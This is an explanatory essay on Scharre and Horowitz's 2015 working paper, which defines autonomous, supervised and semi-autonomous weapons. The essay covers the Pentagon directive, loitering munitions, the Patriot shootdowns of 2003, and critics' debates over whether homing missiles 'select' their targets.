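# Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 taxonomy of autonomy in weapon systems

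## What is the 2015 paper, and what problem was it written to solve?

An autonomous weapon is, loosely, one that finds and attacks targets no person has picked out for it. Since about 2012, governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued over whether to allow such weapons, and nearly as much over which weapons the term covers. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a 23-page paper by Paul Scharre and Michael C. Horowitz, tries to clarify the vocabulary. It separates several meanings of "autonomy", groups existing weapons by the role people play in choosing targets, and proposes definitions of autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

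Scharre and Horowitz published the paper on 13 February 2015, two months before the next United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. It was released through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington. Scharre was a fellow there and directed its 20YY Warfare Initiative, a programme on future war. Horowitz was an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. The paper was the first working paper of the Ethical Autonomy project, which the MacArthur Foundation funded. Later papers were to cover law, morality, policy and strategic stability, with a final report due late in 2015.

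Scharre and Horowitz use "weapon" to mean the whole weapon system, which includes the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensors, the targeting process and any communications links. These parts may be spread across several vehicles, and the human decision can come anywhere in the chain. A missile in flight may have no communications link to a person and still belong to a system in which a pilot chose the target.

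Remotely piloted drones, which dominated the news in those years, fall outside the subject because a person flies the aircraft from a distance and controls every use of its weapons, with relatively little automation. Christof Heyns, a law professor who monitored unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, made the same distinction in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He observed that drones physically remove the operator from the battlefield, while autonomous weapons would also detach people from the decision to kill.

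### How the subject reached the United Nations

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) released "Losing Humanity", a report urging governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch argued that such machines would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm the machines did. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy any country had announced on these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

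Heyns then called for national moratoria in April 2013. The same month, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Consensus*, 2013). States debated Heyns's report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May. This was their first discussion of the matter in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by Article 36, a British disarmament group that belongs to the campaign.

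Talks on the weapons themselves went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states restrict or prohibit particular arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports that on 11 November 2013 France's ambassador, who was to chair the members' annual meeting, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. States extended it to four days and adopted the mandate on 15 November. The mandate covered "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and did not commit states to negotiate.

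The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Dozens of states spoke, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reported that none openly admitted to pursuing fully autonomous weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke about the desirability of such systems. Scharre gave one of the opening technical talks, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014) as "Existing systems and technologies: is there a trend towards increasing autonomy?" That November, delegates had to decide whether to continue the discussions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) urged them to renew the mandate and spend part of the next round clarifying "nascent terminology". The working paper came out three months later.

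### Four definitions already in print

Scharre and Horowitz reprint four earlier definitions in an appendix. The most detailed comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an internal instruction to the American armed forces and the offices that develop and buy their weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it. The directive is meant to assign responsibilities and make "unintended engagements" (unintended attacks) less likely. Its central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

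Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The class also covers human-supervised autonomous systems, whose operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon put "fire and forget" homing missiles in the semi-autonomous class, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the intended targets.

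The directive bans none of these. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. So do supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they do not select people as targets, and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment. Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive all of that review except the legal part. Even officers have misread the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office. CSIS, the Washington think tank that published it, called him "simply wrong" for believing in 2021 that the policy required a human "within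 the decision cycle".

In "Losing Humanity", Human Rights Watch sorted robots by human involvement. A human-in-the-loop robot can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop robot does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop robot does both without human input. These categories resemble those in the Pentagon's directive, but "select" has a different meaning in each text. The directive's glossary defines target selection as determining that a target is to be attacked, so a person who approves a target proposed by a computer has selected it. Human Rights Watch seems to use the word for something a robot can do even when a person has to give the command.

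Heyns adopted the "select and engage" wording for what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He placed weapons along a continuum from drones, with a human in the loop, to machines with humans out of it. Under the scenario then envisaged, he wrote, people would at least remain in a "wider loop", because they would program the goals and decide when to activate the machine. He warned that a supervisor's power to override may be of little use if the machine decides in nanoseconds. In that case, he considered the human out of the loop in practice. He reserved "autonomous" for systems that can function in open, unstructured surroundings, and called household appliances "automatic".

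The fourth definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which convened 21 states and 13 independent experts in Geneva in March 2014. For that meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. It reported that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use, under tight constraints on task, target and setting. The committee gave states its summary at the CCW that May, according to its fuller report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (ICRC 2014).

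The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are older than the 2015 paper, and Scharre and Horowitz present them as common usage. The directive doesn't use them, but a speaker at the Red Cross meeting, whose name the organisers withheld under the Chatham House Rule, had already matched them to the directive's three classes. The same speaker proposed judging a weapon's autonomy by its task, its complexity and the degree of human control, which are also the three dimensions of autonomy in the working paper.

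US Air Force planners used the phrase earlier still, in a May 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft. The loop was the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of decision-making, and they expected machines to complete it in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. Humans would then increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The planners said political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions of letting a machine make lethal decisions.

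Scharre and Horowitz argue that the similarity of the four definitions supports what they call the common-sense view, that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own. The definitions are similar, but they are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because Heyns cites both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch for his wording. The rough agreement between the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch is better evidence, since they published within two days of each other and neither is likely to have copied the other.

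### What the authors wanted to fix

Similar wording did not amount to an agreed definition. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that activists had yet to offer a clear definition of their own or to specify what they wanted to ban. They called unclear basic terms "a recipe for disaster" and said that to conclude already that the world needed a legally binding ban was "putting the cart before the horse". As an example, they cited minimum standards for human control proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Read strictly, they argued, these standards would outlaw kinds of weapon that go back to the catapult.

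The complaint is somewhat unfair to Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, since the paper lists that organisation's definition among those that fit the common-sense view. It is stronger when applied to the word "select". Scharre and Horowitz note that some writers had argued that a homing missile also selects its target, because its seeker does the final searching. On that reading, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. A treaty against weapons that "select and engage" targets might therefore prohibit a handful of unusual systems or a large part of every modern arsenal, depending on what "select" means, and states could sign it without agreeing on the meaning.

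In the paper, Scharre and Horowitz discuss what autonomy is, how weapons already use it, and what an autonomous weapon is, in that order. They leave detailed treatment of law, ethics and policy to the rest of the series. They do not keep entirely to that limit, since they advise against an early ban and state that precision-guided weapons have reduced civilian casualties, citing their own magazine article. Readers at the time seem to have taken the paper mainly as a glossary. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* recommended it for its "useful vocabulary" and said that it did not offer all the answers.

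Scharre and Horowitz base their search for a definition on the premise that autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, "generally do not exist today". They observe that concern about these weapons is usually about future machines, and that activists had described some existing weapons only as "precursors". They conclude that a definition which captures "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong", allowing for rare exceptions. Human Rights Watch also wrote, in its 2013 review of the directive, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Most of the paper is about torpedoes, missiles and air defences already in service, which Scharre and Horowitz survey to learn what a good definition should leave out.

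### The authors' part in US policy

Scharre helped write one of the four definitions that the 2015 paper compares. According to CNAS's introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, he led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. The 2015 paper's author note lists only his posts at CNAS. The paper's preface calls the United States "a notable exception" among states, most of which had no guidelines on autonomy in future weapons.

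Horowitz's known role in the directive came later, when the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and he was director of its emerging capabilities policy office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes him explaining the new version to reporters, which shows that he presented the revision but not that he wrote it. The Department of Defense's reissued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the old definition of an autonomous weapon system almost word for word. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person. In his notes on the revision, Scharre pointed out that the phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" had also stayed the same,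 and called it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

The paper's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon closely follows the directive's, down to the "individual targets or specific groups" that a human has chosen. When Scharre and Horowitz list the Department of Defense among the "diverse set of organizations" whose definitions resemble the common-sense one, one of them is partly citing himself. This doesn't discredit the paper, but the resemblance is not independent evidence that the paper draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in the right place. Both documents also classify homing missiles, which the United States owns in great numbers, as semi-autonomous, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect them. Scharre and Horowitz do let readers check their judgement by naming the weapons in each category and explaining how each one finds its target.

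## What does it mean for a human to be in, on or out of the loop?

Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. In practice, people use the word for three different properties of a machine: its relationship to the person in charge of it, its complexity, and the task it performs.

The three terms describe a person's relationship to a machine. A human is in the loop if the machine stops and waits for human input, on the loop if the machine runs while a person supervises and can step in, and out of the loop if the machine runs and nobody can step in. Even a very simple machine can be fully autonomous in this last sense.

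People usually distinguish "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines by their complexity. An automatic device, such as a toaster or a tripwire, gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings. An automated one follows more complicated rules, and Scharre and Horowitz's examples are programmable thermostats and self-driving cars. Some writers use "autonomous" only for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody could predict their behaviour just by inspecting the code. One example is a robot that taught itself to walk. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the boundaries between these classes are unclear, and their definitions of weapons do not depend on the distinction.

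The task matters because machines that are alike in the other two respects can pose very different risks. A toaster and a mine both rely on simple mechanical switches, and both work with the human out of the loop once someone has set them, but only the mine kills people. A single machine can also perform some tasks alone and leave others to a person. A self-driving car steers and brakes for itself, but its passenger still chooses the destination and perhaps the route.

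Many writers had instead ranked machines by "levels of autonomy", but their levels rarely matched, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave up on the idea. Scharre and Horowitz reject a single scale because the three dimensions vary independently. A mine would rank high on such a scale because nobody supervises it, but low because it is a simple device. A missile with a more sophisticated seeker is more complex than its predecessor, but the same pilot may still pick its targets. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gave the example of a thermostat, which is fully autonomous while its owner is out but supervised when the owner watches and adjusts it from a phone. *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*, a working paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also treats autonomy as three-dimensional.

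The dimensions have independent definitions, but they affect one another in practice. Scharre observed that the more complex a system is, the harder it is for operators to predict what it will do, and therefore to notice when it has gone wrong.

### Two versions of the loop

The paper gives the loop labels twice, first for machines of any kind and then for weapons.

| | Machines in general | Weapons |
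|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for a person. | A person has decided which specific targets, or group of targets, the weapon will attack. |
| Human on the loop | The machine performs the function alone, while a person monitors it and can step in. | The weapon chooses and attacks targets itself, while a person monitors it and can stop it. |
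| Human out of the loop | The machine performs the function alone, and nobody can step in. | The weapon chooses and attacks targets itself, and nobody can monitor it and stop it. |

"On" and "out of" mean much the same in both columns, but "in" changes. For machines in general, a human is in the loop if the machine pauses for human input, whereas a weapon has a human in the loop if a person chose the specific target, even if the weapon never pauses.

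The two tests give opposite results for a fire-and-forget missile, which nobody can control or recall after launch. By the general test the human is out of the loop, because the missile does not wait for human input. Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless put the human in the loop, because a person decided what the missile should hit. The conflict is resolved by specifying the task, and Scharre and Horowitz themselves call it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without doing so. The human is in the loop for selecting the target but out of it for steering the missile over the last stretch of its flight.

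For weapons, the paper's labels refer to selecting and engaging specific targets. Crews can redirect the Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight and cannot redirect many other guided weapons, but the human is in the loop for all of them because a person picked the target. Only when the weapon itself selects the targets does the power to recall it determine whether the human is on the loop or out of the loop.

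### A person chooses the target

The German *Zaunkönig* ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War was one of the first weapons to home on a target. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones that picked up the noise of a ship's propeller and steered the torpedo towards it. Submariners found a ship and aimed at it before firing, rather than sending the torpedo to look for one, and the microphones corrected the aim. Scharre and Horowitz therefore compare it to an unguided projectile with a sensor added.

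Pilots in modern air combat rely more on machines. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile from beyond visual range never sees the enemy aircraft, even as a picture on a screen. A computer reports a possible target, mostly from radar data. The pilot considers that report along with the aircraft's height and speed, its reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal, and the wider situation before deciding whether to attack. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in space and only then start searching for anything that fits their parameters. The pilot has to time and aim these shots so that only the intended aircraft is in the seeker's view.

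The pilot is still in the loop for target selection. But the pilot's choice can be no better than the computer's report, and the label "in the loop" doesn't indicate how good that report was.

### Nobody can step in

The paper's main example of a weapon with the human out of the loop is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. Scharre and Horowitz use that term for a weapon that people launch to search an area for a class of target rather than a particular one. (The term now also covers versions whose operator picks the target.) The Harpy flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar that meets its criteria, then dives into it. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz believed it was the only loitering munition in service. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The US Navy had a comparable weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in the 1980s and retired it in the 1990s.

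The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) also destroys radars, and the paper classes it as a weapon with a human in the loop. The seekers need not differ much in sophistication. What separates the two weapons is the time each has to search, which the paper estimates by dividing maximum range by top speed:

- Harpy: 500 km ÷ 185 km/h ≈ 2.7 hours
- HARM: 90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes

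The Harpy stays in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM, though these figures are rough. A crew that fired a HARM over empty country in the hope of finding a radar would almost certainly waste it, so the crew has to have a target in mind. Scharre put this a little more loosely in 2016, writing that crews must launch the HARM at a "known or likely" target.

The person who fires a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands next to a block of flats, but the person who launches a Harpy can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in the search area.

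A weapon with a long flight time can choose its own target, but it does not have to. Scharre imagined a drone with the same kind of seeker as the Harpy that would search just as widely, but would radio each radar's details to a person and wait for approval before firing. This would put the human back in the loop without reducing search time.

Encapsulated torpedo mines do not fit neatly into the scheme. An ordinary sea mine explodes where it lies, but this type responds to a passing ship by opening a capsule and releasing a torpedo that chases the ship. Scharre and Horowitz report that Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2, and that the United States had retired its own. They consider such a mine closer to a loitering munition than to other mines because, in effect, it selects and attacks targets by itself.

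By the paper's test, the human is out of the loop with an ordinary mine, because nobody chooses which ship or soldier will set it off and nobody can intervene when it goes off. Scharre and Horowitz accept that no person is in the loop when a mine detonates, but say that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out because they are simple, predictable and immobile, and people know where they are. These are sensible reasons to worry less about mines, but they concern complexity and movement, which are separate from the human's role in choosing targets.

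### A person watches and can stop the weapon

Weapons with a human on the loop are mostly defences against missiles and rockets, which can arrive too fast or in too great a number for a person to approve each shot. People set the criteria for firing in advance, and the system fires at whatever meets them. The paper's examples include Aegis, which protects ships and entered service with the US Navy in 1983, and the land-based Patriot.

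Patriot can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

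Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences of this kind, and later writers have often made the claim stronger than the evidence supports. The paper's most careful wording is that 30 nations "employ or have in development" at least one such system. Appendix B lists 16 systems, six for air and missile defence and ten to protect ground vehicles. Three of the 16 were not yet in service. The appendix names 29 countries as operators. The thirtieth, South Africa, is listed only as the manufacturing country of the LEDS-150, a vehicle defence due in 2015 that had drawn interest from foreign customers but had no listed operator.

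Elsewhere, the same paper states that the 30 nations already "use" or "operate" these weapons. Scharre wrote in 2016 that at least 30 countries "employ" them. The Wall Street Journal's *Meet the New Robot Army* (2018), which CNAS excerpted on its website, gives the figure as "more than 30 nations". The stronger wording may still have been true, because Appendix B may leave out some operators. It lists 25 navies as having Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships, but names only 16 of the countries. The count is also out of date. The appendix lists 13 countries operating Patriot, and CSIS's online reference page *Patriot* now lists 18.

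Scharre and Horowitz stress that armed forces had used these weapons only in limited ways. The weapons defended bases and vehicles with people in them, and fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people. Their operators worked on the same ship, vehicle or base and could disable them by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it.

Weapons that target only objects can still kill people, because many aircraft carry crews. Scharre and Horowitz note a possible exception to this restriction, a South Korean sentry gun that targets people. Their sources disagreed about whether it could fire without an operator's approval.

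### When the supervisor is too slow

Heyns warned that a slow supervisor is in effect out of the loop, and that the supervisor may also have no practical access to the information behind the machine's decision. Scharre and Horowitz quote the passage without answering it directly, but they concede a good part of it. They write that attacks by supervised weapons unfold so quickly that operators may be unable to prevent a wrong one, though they can stop the system from continuing.

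The ability to stop later shots is valuable because, as Scharre wrote in 2016, the harm a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. He agreed with Heyns that speed can reduce supervision to an "illusion of control", as when a self-driving car in dense traffic depends on an inattentive passenger to grab the wheel. The loop category alone does not determine how much damage a weapon can do. A supervised battery with many missiles can hit several wrong targets before anyone reacts, while a single Harpy can hit at most one, even though its operator may be unable to recall it.

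Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, on about 23 March. Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly failed. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, and the operator accepted the computer's identification and authorised the shot. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

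FlightGlobal (2004), in its account of the British inquiry, describes the battery as being in "autonomous mode". The phrase probably means that the crew was working cut off from its headquarters, because FlightGlobal attributes the mode to the battery's communications. This is another sense of "autonomous" that describes the soldiers rather than the weapon, so the apparent contradiction is probably only a difference in wording.

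By the paper's test, a human was in the loop for the attack on the Tornado, because the operator decided to attack that particular object. The operator mistakenly believed it was a missile.

Commanders then ordered launchers to standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker apparently locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

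This time the human was on the loop, because nobody had chosen the aircraft as a target and the order that released the missile was not meant as an order to fire. Even the people who set out these labels can easily misapply them. Scharre says the battery was in an "auto-fire" mode, but writes a few pages later that humans were "in the loop" for both shootdowns.

Scharre takes some comfort from what followed, because people regained control before there were many more accidents. Hawley's account suggests that much of the credit belongs to people above the launch crews. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain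 what they had hit.

Patriot's automatic mode was a poor match for its setting. Hawley traces its control logic to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that would have operated at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk was worth taking. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode, but success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that, over 30 days in 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. The board reported that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators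 more control.

Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Hawley argues that people are bad at supervising machines that nearly always work. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators lose track of the situation, and their skills fade from lack of practice. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still wants automatic modes for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

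*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. The question of what the operator contributes therefore applies beyond the Patriot's automatic mode.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says Congress should require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. It argues that an operator with less time can end up approving attacks without thinking. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

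The exemption is understandable, since five seconds may be too long to wait when a missile is about to hit a ship, but it covers the weapons to which Heyns's objection applies most directly. A few more seconds would not necessarily have saved the Tornado either, because its attackers had a false identification and training that discouraged doubt. The proposal does at least set a measurable condition, whereas "in the loop" means only that a person chose the target, whether or not that person had the time, information or training to refuse.

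## Which weapons count as autonomous under the paper's definitions, and does the line hold?

Scharre and Horowitz liked the common-sense definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets on its own, but thought it too loose in practice. Military planners need to know which research programmes it covers, and activists need to know what to scrutinise. The most likely autonomous weapons of the near future were loitering munitions, which can carry the same sensors as ordinary homing missiles, so a usable definition had to distinguish the two. Scharre and Horowitz reworded the Pentagon's three definitions to do this.

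| | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it "can" select and engage targets with no further action by a human operator. | Once activated, it "is intended to" select and engage targets when no human has decided on those specific targets. |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous system whose operators can step in and end an attack, even after a malfunction, before the damage becomes unacceptable. | An autonomous system that operators can monitor and, if necessary, halt. |
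| Semi-autonomous weapon | Once activated, it is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that a human operator has selected. | It automates at least one targeting function and is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that a human has decided on. |

The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. A homing missile could meet both tests, since it can hit a ship that nobody chose if that ship strays into the seeker's view. The Pentagon avoided the overlap by listing such missiles as semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz instead define both classes by intention. They give no reason for the change. One effect is that a missile that hits the wrong ship has failed but still counts as semi-autonomous.

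The paper's definition depends on intention, which is harder to check than capability. An outsider with access to a weapon's seeker could test what it recognises, but not what its owners plan to do with it. The definition also leaves open whether the designer's or the crew's intention counts. The Pentagon did not adopt this definition. Human Rights Watch found that the department's 2023 directive still defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, although Horowitz by then ran one of the department's policy offices.

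The other main change clarifies what "on its own" means. The directive's phrase "without further intervention" seems to cover fire-and-forget missiles, because nobody can intervene after launch. Under the new wording they are semi-autonomous, because a person decided beforehand what they should hit. The definition of a supervised weapon became looser, because it no longer requires that operators be able to intervene before the damage is unacceptable. A weapon still qualifies if its operator can't stop the first wrong shot but can stop the second.

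In their definitions, Scharre and Horowitz use "decide" only for people, to avoid "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will" and to direct attention to what the person launching the weapon has or has not chosen. Elsewhere in the paper they are less strict, and write of a robot "deciding who to kill". They also suggest replacing "autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "semi-autonomous" with "human-targeted", though their formal definitions keep the older terms. The suggested labels have the advantage of naming the function that matters. A missile given a better seeker and the ability to dodge defences and change its own route would be more autonomous in the ordinary sense, but could still be human-targeted.

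### Does a homing missile select its target?

In November 2014, Scharre and Horowitz asked in a magazine article whether homing munitions, which nearly every modern military uses, were "killer robots" (CNAS's *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014)). Mark Gubrud, a physicist who wanted many autonomous weapons banned, published a reply, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published its own piece on missiles and human control. The working paper cites both pieces in the footnote explaining its new wording. The following April, Gubrud (2015) wrote that the new wording "clarifies very little".

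Gubrud's objection concerns missiles that crews launch before the target is within the seeker's range. Such a missile has to find its target later, without help, and it attacks whatever its sensor finds. He calls any system that works without further human intervention "operationally autonomous". If it does what its owners wanted, he argues, that only means it has not malfunctioned yet. He also rejects the rule about "decide". An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel turns radar and infrared signals into a score and attacks if the score is high enough, which to an engineer is a decision. Designers can set the threshold high, but a missile that attacked only when certain would never hit anything.

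Scharre and Horowitz reply that crews fire these missiles in a specific direction at a specific target. The seeker covers a limited area for a limited time, so it should detect only what the crew chose. This reply rests partly on the weapon's design, since a short flight makes a blind shot useless, as with the HARM. It also depends on how people use the weapon, because only the pilot's timing and aim keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge in a footnote that doctrine and procedures must be examined as well as technical specifications.

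Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon system to include the targeting process, so a missile can change category without any change to its hardware. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, similarly notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that if a crew widens the release settings until the seeker may home in on any member of a class of targets within a search area, the missile begins to select targets. An inspector who examined only the missile could not tell whether its owners meant it to select targets.

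Gubrud's best example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the ship it will attack and plans its approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon told a New York Times reporter that the missile was semi-autonomous. Under the paper's definitions, that is right if someone has chosen that ship or fleet, but wrong if the missile's task is to find any enemy warship in an area. The label matters because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the directive's senior review, though not from its tests of whether a weapon works as intended, as an article in War on the Rocks explains.

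The Pentagon's wording partly supports Gubrud. Its 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "including guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". Heather Roff, who compiled a database of 284 deployed weapon systems, asked whether "select" in the directive's definition meant "detect" (Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*). Her data showed a push for better target identification, which makes longer searches more practical. Still, the usual classification has survived. A speaker in ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* classes a fire-and-forget missile that homes on radars as semi-autonomous, because the pilot believes there is a legitimate target before launching it.

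The reply to Gubrud therefore works well for short-range weapons. For long-range ones it depends on trusting the user.

### Do autonomous weapons already exist?

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Rebecca Crootof disputes the premise that autonomous weapons generally do not exist. She defines an autonomous weapon system as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets", based on information it gathers and constraints that people program. Her test is whether a person must take an affirmative action before the weapon uses lethal force against a specific target. She counts Israeli and British fire-and-forget missiles as autonomous, along with reported sentry systems in Israel, Russia and South Korea, and Chinese and Russian sea mines that release torpedoes. Scharre and Horowitz also count the mines as autonomous.

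The disagreement affects the case for a ban. Crootof favors regulation over a ban. She argues that armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully, so the class cannot be inherently unlawful, and that states will not give up weapons they find useful. Scharre and Horowitz also oppose an early ban, but for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that the weapons mostly don't exist yet and are poorly understood.

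Scharre and Horowitz's own definition makes the premise look weaker than they suggest. A supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, and by their count some 30 states had such defences or were developing them. They call these a "notable exception" because crews use them narrowly and under close supervision. Those are reasons to worry less about the weapons, but they do not change who selects the target. The exception is small by type of weapon, since homing missiles are far more varied and common, but large by number of states.

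The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Scharre and Horowitz assume that autonomous weapons generally do not exist, reject definitions that would cover many existing weapons, and then count the common-sense definition's fit with that assumption in its favour. This is an acceptable way to find out what people mean by a term, and Crootof herself describes the assumption as a nearly universal consensus, shared by supporters and opponents of a ban. But choosing a definition that leaves out homing missiles does not show that they raise no similar problems. That requires a separate argument, which the paper bases on the missiles' limited search time and the human choice of target.

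Horowitz (2016) states the assumption more strongly in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writing that the category includes only weapons that work in ways "appreciably different from the weapons of today". Taken literally, this would exclude every existing weapon, yet he says in the same essay that the Harpy is arguably autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz add that if weapons as old as homing munitions counted, the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate is about the future. A treaty could define autonomous weapons broadly and then exempt particular classes, and he proposed allowing automated defences against incoming munitions under human supervision and within a limited range. This seems a good answer, because a broad definition need not lead to a broad ban, though states would have to bargain over the exemptions.

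### When does a group become a class?

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific groups" of targets, but the definition doesn't limit how large a group can be, how far apart its members can be, or how long the weapon can search for them. Scharre and Horowitz's test case is the sensor fuzed weapon, an American bomb that releases submunitions over a group of tanks. Each submunition uses its own seeker to home in on a vehicle, and no person decides which submunition hits which tank.

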